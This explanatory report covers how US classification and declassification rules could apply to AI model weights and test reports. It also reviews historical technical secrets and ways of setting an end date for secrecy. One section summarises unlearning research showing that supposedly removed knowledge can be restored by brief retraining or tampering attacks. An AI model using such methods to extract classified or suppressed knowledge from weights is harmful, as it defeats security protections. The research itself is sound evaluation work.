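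Records from 2001 reach the 25-year deadline at the end of December 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that important material about the September 11 attacks is still classified. The material includes a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to the president and 17 interview transcripts, all from the commission that investigated the attacks. The board notes that the commission wanted this material released.

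### Asking for a review

Someone who doesn't want to wait can request a mandatory declassification review. The agency must review the information if the request describes the document well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. The process resembles a Freedom of Information Act request, but the agency has to reconsider whether the information should be classified, and a requester who loses can appeal to the interagency panel instead of suing.

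The process does not cover information that the current president's White House staff produced, or information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit, so Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the AI testing framework probably rules out this route for the framework until the case ends. A requester may also struggle to describe a secret test report she has never seen. If the report's existence is classified, the agency can refuse to say whether it exists. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* records that the panel has upheld two such refusals by the CIA.

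A requester can go to the panel if the agency rejects both her request and her internal appeal, or if it does not answer the request within a year or the internal appeal within 180 days. The panel has members from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the director of national intelligence and the national security adviser's staff. The CIA can add a voting member in cases involving its own information. An agency that loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified during the appeal.

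The panel is fairly generous to the few people whose cases it decides. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives these figures:

| Appeals panel, fiscal 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| New appeals | 34 |
| Appeals decided | 14 |
| Appeals closed because they were invalid or withdrawn | 44 |
| Appeals waiting, approximately | 1,200 |
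| Documents in the decided appeals | 33 |
| Declassified in full | 20 |
| Declassified in part | 6 |
| Kept classified as before | 7 |

Requesters thus got more information from 26 of 33 documents, or 79 percent. The rate was similar from 1996 to fiscal 2015, when the panel reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). But these rates are weak evidence of how the panel would treat a report on a recent AI model. The 2024 cases included papers on Laos in 1961 and the Gulf War of 1991, and people presumably appeal when they think they have a good chance. The appellants are also an unusual group, since a small number of researchers dominate the process, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024).

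The wait is the main problem. If the panel kept receiving and closing appeals at the 2024 rate, it would need about 50 years to clear those already waiting. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office tried to shorten the wait with new procedures, set out in *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026). The panel can now send a case back to an agency that never answered. The agency then gets another year to decide the original request, or another 180 days to decide an internal appeal. Agencies must also treat the panel's decisions as precedents and update their classification guides to match.

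The rule on precedents could be valuable for AI. If the panel decided that the general type of attack a model can carry out doesn't need to be secret, agencies would have to apply that reasoning to later reports. Sending cases back is less promising. It may clear some old cases, but it gives a slow agency more time, and the notice sets no penalty for missing the second deadline.

The same panel hears appeals from authorized holders of classified information who challenge its classification. The order encourages such challenges and forbids retaliation, but appeals are very rare. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided one, from someone at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were classified. More precise marking of an AI test report could help by letting cleared staff pass the unclassified parts to the engineers who have to fix the model.

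### Release in the public interest

In "exceptional cases", the order allows information to be released even if it still meets every condition for secrecy. The head of an agency or its senior security official weighs the public interest against the expected damage. For example, if a model used in hospitals had a dangerous fault, an official might disclose the fault even though attackers could exploit it for a few weeks. But nobody can compel the official to do so, because the order leaves the decision to the official's discretion and gives the public no right to challenge it in court.

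Members of Congress can ask the Public Interest Declassification Board to recommend that the president release particular records, and both chambers have recently made such requests. Congress can also order a review by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) cites a provision for fiscal 2022 that required the director of national intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the September 11 attacks. The word "appropriately" left officials to decide much of what to release. A law on AI testing would be more effective if it named the documents, such as the framework of July 2026, and set a deadline.

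### Ending a special access program

Officials can relax secrecy without making anything public. The table separates five decisions that news reports could easily confuse.

| Decision | What changes | What may stay restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrading | The level falls, for example from Top Secret to Secret | The information is still classified |
| Moving information out of a SAP | People no longer need the program's special permission | They still need a clearance and a need to know |
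| Ending a SAP | The program's access list and extra rules end | Each secret stays classified unless someone declassifies it |
| Declassifying | The information no longer needs protection as classified | Trade secrets, private details and controlled unclassified information |
| Lifting an export control | A company no longer needs a license to share the product | Anything the government has classified, and anything the company keeps to itself |

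If the Air Force wanted many more pilots to train with the decoy drone that its team designed with a commercial model, officials could move the drone's basic performance out of the SAP and keep it Secret. If the foreign radar later went out of service, they could end the program. They would still have to decide separately whether to declassify the radar data, the designs and the tuned version of the model, because some of these might reveal how American intelligence studies other radars. By contrast, nobody had to declassify Anthropic's models when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on them in June 2026.

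Under section 119 of Title 10, the Defense Department must report to the congressional defense committees at least 14 days before it changes a SAP's classification or makes classified information about the program public. The report must describe the change, give the reasons and mention any planned announcement. In exceptional circumstances the department can give less notice, but it must still report before the change and explain why the notice was short. The committees can object, but this rule doesn't let them stop the release.

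Declassification does not guarantee publication either. An agency that declassifies a document after a review must release it unless another law allows the agency to withhold it. The draft legislation that CBS News described in June would give the defense secretary new authority to withhold some unclassified records. If the government declassified weights that a company had built under contract, the company could still object that publication would reveal its trade secrets.

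### Why nuclear secrets follow a separate route

Restricted Data has no ten-year default and no automatic release after 25 years, because it is classified under the Atomic Energy Act, not the executive order. To declassify it, the Energy Department must decide that it can be published without undue risk to "the common defense and security." If the data mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any dispute.

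The two departments can also move information of this kind into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, the information stays classified, and both departments must agree before it is released. The interagency appeals panel cannot declassify either category.

If a developer's weights contained Restricted Data, they could stay secret indefinitely. Restricted Data has no set date for declassification, and nobody can yet separate the nuclear information from the rest of a model, so a small amount of it could keep the whole file secret.

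### Releasing a model trained on secrets

In March, The Decoder relayed the Defense Department's plan to train models on classified data. By September, officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Tuning can use unclassified data, so this doesn't show that any of those models contains secrets. But an agency that trains a model on secret reports will eventually have to decide what to do with that model.

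The agency has four main options:

- *Destroy the weights.* This prevents anyone from extracting the secrets from them. It also destroys evidence that investigators or historians might need, and an agency needs approval under federal records rules before it destroys official records.
- *Train again without the secret data.* If the agency started from a commercial model and kept an untouched copy, it can simply go back to that copy. If the secrets were part of the original training, it has to pay for most of that training again.
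- *Try to remove the secrets and test the result.* This keeps most of the model's usefulness, but the agency must be confident that nothing important remains.
- *Release only outputs.* A reviewer can read the model's answers and redact them like any other document. The weights stay classified.

The third option, called unlearning, uses further training to make a model lose particular knowledge while keeping its other abilities. The evidence so far is discouraging. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tried to remove a set of facts from a model using several methods, then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The model recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy, so most of the supposedly removed facts were still in the weights.

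This is close to what a foreign intelligence service might do. It may already know some of the secrets in a training set, perhaps from a leak, and could use those to recover the rest. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. So few steps take very little time or money.

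Both studies are about knowledge that models acquired during their main training. Deeb and Roger found that information learned in a short additional round of training was easier to remove, which is encouraging for a commercial model that an agency had only tuned on secret reports. But the agency could then usually go back to the original model, which would be safer than removal and probably cheaper.

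Leaving data out of training from the start works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove dangerous biology. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of text. They could still use such material when someone included it in a question.

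It may be possible to get a similar result with less computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed some knowledge in a model and then trained a fresh network to imitate it. The fresh network learned much less of the suppressed knowledge, because it copied the first model's behavior and not its weights. In some of the tests, this method was about as robust as retraining on filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. The tests used small models and fairly simple tasks, so an agency should not yet rely on the method to remove the names of informants.

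Testing can't fully settle the matter either, because a cleared team that fails to extract any secrets has shown only that its own methods did not work. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep trying, with better methods than the team had. The order allows officials to reclassify released information only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention, which they could not do with a file that thousands of people had downloaded.

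For now, an agency should normally return to a clean copy of the model and release selected outputs from the secret version. The outputs would often be more useful to the public than the model's weights. Someone investigating an air strike, for example, would learn more from the questions officers asked and the answers they received. Letting the public query the secret model would be riskier, because nobody could review every answer in advance, and a patient user could ask thousands of harmless-looking questions and combine the replies to infer secrets.

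The weights would be much easier to release if all the secrets in the training data had been declassified. The executive order requires anyone who combines several classified sources to list them. An agency that kept such a list for its training data could check which reports were still classified. It could also avoid adding one 25-year secret to a collection that would otherwise be declassified in three years, since the longest period applies to the whole file.

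### A model classified in January 2027

Suppose the government buys the weights of a new model outright, and an official classifies them in January 2027 because the model is unusually good at breaking into networks. The model has seen no secret data. If the official chooses no other date, the timetable would look like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | Other developers may release models with similar abilities |
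| January 2028 | Someone who requested a review at the start, and got no answer, can appeal to the panel |
| Early 2029 or later | The agency's extra year ends, if the panel sends the case back |
| January 2037 | The ten-year default expires |
| December 31, 2052 | Automatic declassification, if the weights are a permanent record and no exemption applies |
| December 31, 2057 | The latest date if the agency gets five more years because the weights are hard to review |
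| December 31, 2077 | The normal limit for exempt records |

The 2037 date should come first, so the later dates matter only if the official chose a longer period or someone later extended it. The five-year delay comes from an existing rule for media that make a review "more difficult or costly", and model weights seem likely to qualify.

The first row depends on how quickly others catch up. Published estimates, now old, put leading models about three to ten months ahead of their open-weight or Chinese rivals. If a comparable model became public after ten months, the default would keep the original model classified for another nine years. Publication elsewhere would not declassify the original, but officials should then ask what damage its disclosure could still do.

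The order already lets an official choose an event instead of a date, which is a better solution. For this model, the event could be the release of any open-weight model that passes the same test. The official could add a review after 12 months in case nobody notices the release. Such an event would work less well for a model trained on intelligence reports, since a rival's progress in AI doesn't make an informant's name less sensitive.

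### The Defense Department's classification pilot

Earlier declassification dates would create more reviews, and the government already has too few people to do them. Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff in fiscal 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Of these, 390 worked on automatic declassification, 97 on mandatory reviews and 539 on Freedom of Information requests. The Defense Department alone has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, more than the 87 million pages the whole government reviewed in fiscal 2015.

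On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. The Air Force secretary has 180 days, until April 3, 2027, to start using it on a small scale, according to ExecutiveGov. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (Federal News Network, November 24, 2026) describes the rollout as a way to help with the growing volume of classified material.

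The word "reference" leaves some doubt about how much ACME will decide. ACME could store officials' decisions, find contradictions between guides and suggest how to mark a new document, but an authorized official would still have to make each new judgment. If officials approved its suggestions without reading them, that requirement would formally remain but have little effect.

The State Department began testing AI for this work on diplomatic cables in 2022, and by June 2024 it had used the process to review 450,000 of them. Cables are relatively easy to review because they are digital and have a standard format. Scanned pages with handwritten notes would be harder. The Defense Department has not said which AI models ACME will use.

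Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, thinks automation could reduce both overclassification and mislabeling, but could also make mistakes faster (quoted in Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). He also worries that an adversary could combine many separately harmless releases to work out a secret, or get information from an ally with weaker security.

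Even if ACME wrongly cleared only one page in a thousand, reviewing all 140 million pages would clear 140,000 that should have stayed secret. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and leaving the pages in a warehouse also does harm. The department could start with old records on subjects that are no longer sensitive, have people check a random sample, and publish the rates of both wrongful release and wrongful withholding. A pilot that counted only wrongful releases would favor a system that kept everything classified.

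## What ended earlier technical secrets

The best-known technical secrets of the past century ended because someone else made the same discovery, the armed forces needed to use a weapon openly, companies wanted to sell the technology, allies needed to see it, or a politician decided to release it. Most releases had more than one of these causes, and declassification reviews of old documents played little part.

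| Secret | How long it lasted | What ended it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of the atomic bomb | About three years | The bomb's use, and President Truman's decision to publish a history in August 1945 | Outsiders could study the physics, but not the bomb's design |
| Laser fusion | At least 23 years, to December 1993 | Foreign publications, pressure from scientists and a new energy secretary | About 80 percent of the information came out |
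| Two American encryption inventions | Months, in 1978 | Public protests | The government lifted its secrecy orders |
| British public-key cryptography | 27 years officially, about six in practice | Discovery by American academics | Britain revealed its work in 1997, when the methods were already in wide use |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | About ten years, to November 1988 | The need to fly by day | Normal training, and soon much better photographs |
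| CORONA spy satellites | About 35 years, to February 1995 | A presidential order | More than 800,000 images became public |
| US military space programs | Nearly 20 years under a 2004 policy | The need to share with allies and industry | Slow moves to lower levels of secrecy, with little made public |

### Independent discovery

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible, and two colleagues had found practical methods by 1974. American academics published the idea in 1976 and a working system in 1977. After that, the main secret GCHQ had left was that it had been first, which it didn't disclose until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Independent discovery had destroyed most of the secret's value without any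 decision to declassify it, but didn't force GCHQ to disclose its own work.

In the United States, the NSA tried to stop outsiders from publishing their own inventions. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle applied for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler in October 1977. The following April they received a secrecy order with no explanation, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Two NSA directorates had opposed classifying the scrambler, according to an agency history excerpted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One senior official thought it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were public. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, requested the order anyway, choosing to "err on the side of national security", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

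George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, received a similar order. Both cases caused a public controversy, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The techniques were already public in April, so the main change by October was the amount of protest.

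Secrecy around laser fusion lasted much longer. Researchers use lasers to compress a small pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse, which could one day provide energy but also involves physics relevant to hydrogen bombs. The US Atomic Energy Commission had classification rules for this work by July 1970, when it issued its *WNP-35 Classification Bulletin* (1970). By 1993, foreign researchers were publishing results that in many cases duplicated secret American ones, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

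Foreign publication was a good reason to release the American results, but it did not determine when they were released. The Energy Department's classification staff had concluded in August 1992 that much nuclear information no longer needed protection. O'Leary, the new energy secretary, adopted that view and announced the release in *Openness* (1993). She mentioned letters from Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb, asking her to let American scientists talk to their European counterparts. The department withheld the other 20 percent of the information because it might help someone build a weapon.

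### Use in the open

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data (2017), that he knows of no other secret weapon whose history came out within days of its first use.

Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to judge nuclear policy, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to protect the remaining secrets. Officials thought that releasing selected facts would make it easier to hide the rest, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. Thousands of people were about to leave the project, and Smyth's history showed them what they could safely discuss. Groves wanted it to name more scientists so that they would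 not reveal secrets while claiming credit.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes what Groves cut from the Smyth Report. Groves kept the basic nuclear physics and removed the work on bomb design. He also removed the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an ordinary scientist could hardly repeat that work without unavailable materials. In effect, he published only what outsiders could work out for themselves.

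Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb soon wrote a textbook from the published physics. They submitted it in 1946, but security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and they agreed to leave out implosion, which detonates a bomb by compressing its core. This account comes from the child of one of the physicists, in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Such omissions had limited effect in keeping the Soviet Union ignorant. An internal history written in 1944 claimed that American agents had prevented any substantial leak, but Soviet spies had already penetrated the project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017).

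The F-117, an attack aircraft that was very hard to detect by radar, entered service in October 1983. The Defense Department did not admit it existed until November 1988, when the Air Force already had 52 of the 59 it had ordered. The department disclosed it mainly because the aircraft needed to fly in daylight to operate with other units, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It’s Been Flying 5 Years*.

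Secrecy had made training awkward. Crews flew at night from a remote base in Nevada, and most could not tell their families where they had been. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) reports that disoriented pilots crashed in 1986 and 1987. Darkness may have contributed, but the article also attributes the crashes to the cockpit layout, and the aircraft still flew mostly at night after 1988. After the announcement, pilots could practice by day and join large exercises.

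The department still withheld the aircraft's dimensions and speed, and its official photograph showed the aircraft from an oblique angle. Five months later, a magazine published a telephoto image of the aircraft's full outline, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. Once the aircraft flew openly, officials could no longer choose which details people saw.

### Customers and allies

Commercial demand was a major reason the United States loosened its export rules on encryption. The methods were already in textbooks, so the rules restricted the spread of products rather than secrets. Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, where they had foreign competitors. Lawsuits such as *Bernstein* added pressure. The government took most commercial encryption off its munitions list in 1996 and relaxed the remaining controls considerably in 2000. The rules were also easy to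 evade. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code in books, which they could export legally, and scanned it back into computers overseas.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies commercialize nuclear technology under federal oversight, according to The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025).

Allies have had less success than customers in ending secrecy. Under a 2004 Defense Department policy, most of the Space Force's satellites were in special access programs (SAPs), according to Janes. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a replacement around the end of 2023. The new policy is classified, but Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘completely rewrites’ classification policy for secret space programs* (2024) reports that officials now need a technical reason to put a space program in a SAP. John Plumb, the Pentagon official behind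 the change, wanted more people inside the government and among its allies to have access, but he told reporters that making things unclassified was "not actually a thing I'm all that concerned about."

Nearly a year later, no American space system had finished moving to a lower classification level. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, explained that staff had to transfer all of a system's information from one set of networks to another, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite New Policy, Space Force Remains Stymied by Classification* (2024).

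GAO's *Space Operations* (2025) found that outdated classification guides still prevented officials from sharing information that the department wanted allies to have. The allies could complain, but they could not make an American office update its guides. Allies also missed one space exercise they had joined in earlier years, because the organizers based it on a plan that foreigners could not see. GAO's three public recommendations were still open in July 2026, according to FDD's *Space Force Is Deepening Allied Cooperation. Congress Should Track the Results* (2026).

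### Harmless secrets that nobody releases

CORONA, America's first series of spy satellites, took photographs from 1960 to 1972. According to Ruffner (1996), in *Declassification's Great Leap Forward*, an official task force had decided by early 1994 that releasing the pictures would not threaten national security. Other officials worried about admitting that the satellites had photographed friendly countries and the United States itself. They also feared that the public would use the Freedom of Information Act to ask for material from newer satellites. The plan stalled when lawyers advised that only the president could declassify a satellite system.

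Scientists with security clearances who used spy satellite pictures for environmental research argued for releasing some of the older data, according to New Security Beat. Vice President Al Gore, who shared their interest, took the CORONA pictures out of a broader declassification order still under discussion and pressed for a separate one, which President Clinton signed in February 1995.

The White House's *Executive Order 12951* (1995) gave officials 18 months to hand over the pictures. It also required them to review imagery from other obsolete wide-area film satellites within five years, but did not require them to release any. The government did not declassify the HEXAGON satellite program, CORONA's successor, until 2011. Parts of a satellite program may stay classified even after a release, as happened with images of Israel, according to the National Security Archive.

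Independent discovery is the only one of the five causes that needs no one's permission, though it destroys a secret's value while leaving it classified. Open use comes close, because nobody could drop an atomic bomb unnoticed, but officials still chose what to publish about it. Commercial demand, allied needs and political decisions all needed someone to push for disclosure, such as an angry inventor, a software company or a vice president. Without such a person or group, a secret can stay classified for decades after it has become harmless.

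### How well these cases fit AI

Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The comparison fits training methods fairly well. Someone who had read the Smyth Report still needed uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, just as someone who reads about a training method still needs a great many chips to make a frontier model. Officials could also apply Groves's rule to AI by leaving alone ideas that a university could test on a few chips and considering secrecy only for results that require a very large training run.

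The comparison fits model weights poorly because they are the finished product. A thief can copy them without removing the original. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. A criminal gang might run a few copies on rented servers, while a state that wanted to run a hundred thousand at once would need large data centers. A shortage of chips therefore does more to limit the scale of misuse than to prevent it. Chips are also on general sale, unlike plutonium.

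Encryption methods spread easily because, like many algorithmic secrets, they fit into a short paper or a few pages of code. A frontier model's weights are too large to print in a book, but anyone could copy them over a network once someone posted them. The bigger difference is that strong encryption mostly protected its users, which was a strong argument for selling it widely. Publicly releasing a model that can break into networks would not give defenders the head start they need.

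Military use seems likely to expose fewer secrets about AI than it did about weapons such as the F-117. A model has no shape to photograph, and an enemy who sees a raid may never learn that a model planned it. But the armed forces could have another reason to relax the secrecy, because commanders can't include a model in their plans if they don't know it exists.

A model becomes obsolete much faster than a satellite, so its weights and test results should become harmless sooner. Officials may still resist releasing them, arguing as they did in 1994 that release would weaken the protection of newer systems. That argument would be stronger for AI, because developers often reuse methods from one model in the next. Lowering a model's classification could also be slow, since staff would have to check its stored answers and tuned versions as well as the papers about it.

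### Giving an AI secret an end from the start

An agency could decide how a secret will end when it first classifies it, so that release does not depend on someone pushing for it later. The three designs below are inferences from these cases and from existing rules, not published proposals. People who want to keep the secret could game any of them, and people who want it released could game some.

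The current order allows declassification to be tied to an event, so the secrecy around a model's hacking ability could end when an open-weight model passes the same test. Under a similar condition, the secrecy around GCHQ's discovery could have ended in 1977 if someone had been required to check whether the condition was met.

An agency that wanted to keep the secret could avoid testing new open-weight models, make the test harder, or argue that a slightly lower score was not a match. It could also press developers not to publish their weights, which would be a harmful side effect. Someone who wanted the secret out could train an open-weight model just to pass the test, though this would be hard while the tasks were secret.

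The agency should therefore set the test and the pass mark at the start. A separate laboratory could run the test on the leading open-weight models every three months, and the secrecy would lapse if nobody ran it. The rule would also need a fixed end date, because a rival state might match the model without publishing anything. For an algorithmic secret, the event that ends secrecy would have to be publication of the method itself, since two developers can reach the same capability in different ways.

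A short renewable term would end the secrecy after, say, six months unless an official renewed it. Invention secrecy shows how this can fail. The 1951 law required yearly renewal, except during the national emergency that Truman had declared the previous December. A U.S. Congress report found that this exception lasted 27 years, until March 1979. The number of secrecy orders rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958.

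Officials could also renew secrets in bulk. An agency with 500 AI secrets on six-month terms would have to make 1,000 decisions a year, or about four every working day, and would soon be approving whole lists at once. It could also restart a secret's term by calling each updated model a new secret. To prevent both, an agency could reserve short terms for its most important AI secrets and require a new written reason and a more senior signature for each renewal. These rules should have no emergency exception, and unchanged information should keep its original date when it appears in a new version of the model.

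In November 1945 Groves asked his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, to draft a declassification policy. According to OSTI, Tolman's committee of scientists doubted that hiding scientific information could protect the country for long, and it sorted the project's topics by whether they should be released. Reviewers declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many scientists outside the project thought insignificant. The committee's members understood the science, but they came from the project, and Groves appointed the senior reviewers.

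An agency could weaken an AI panel by choosing sympathetic members, showing them only some of the evidence, or delaying. The existing appeals panel has a long backlog. Members could also have conflicts of interest, since many AI experts work for AI companies or own shares in them. One might vote to release a competitor's method. It would help if Congress appointed some members, all members disclosed their investments, and the panel chose its own cases. The rules could also let a secret expire if the agency failed to answer the panel within 60 days. The president would probably keep the power to overrule the panel, but could be required to announce each time he used it.

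A short term is probably the best starting point, because it puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the secret. In 1994 the burden fell on the people who wanted to release pictures that a task force had already found harmless. An event could also end the term early. The panel could settle disputes about whether the event had happened and approve any renewal beyond the second.
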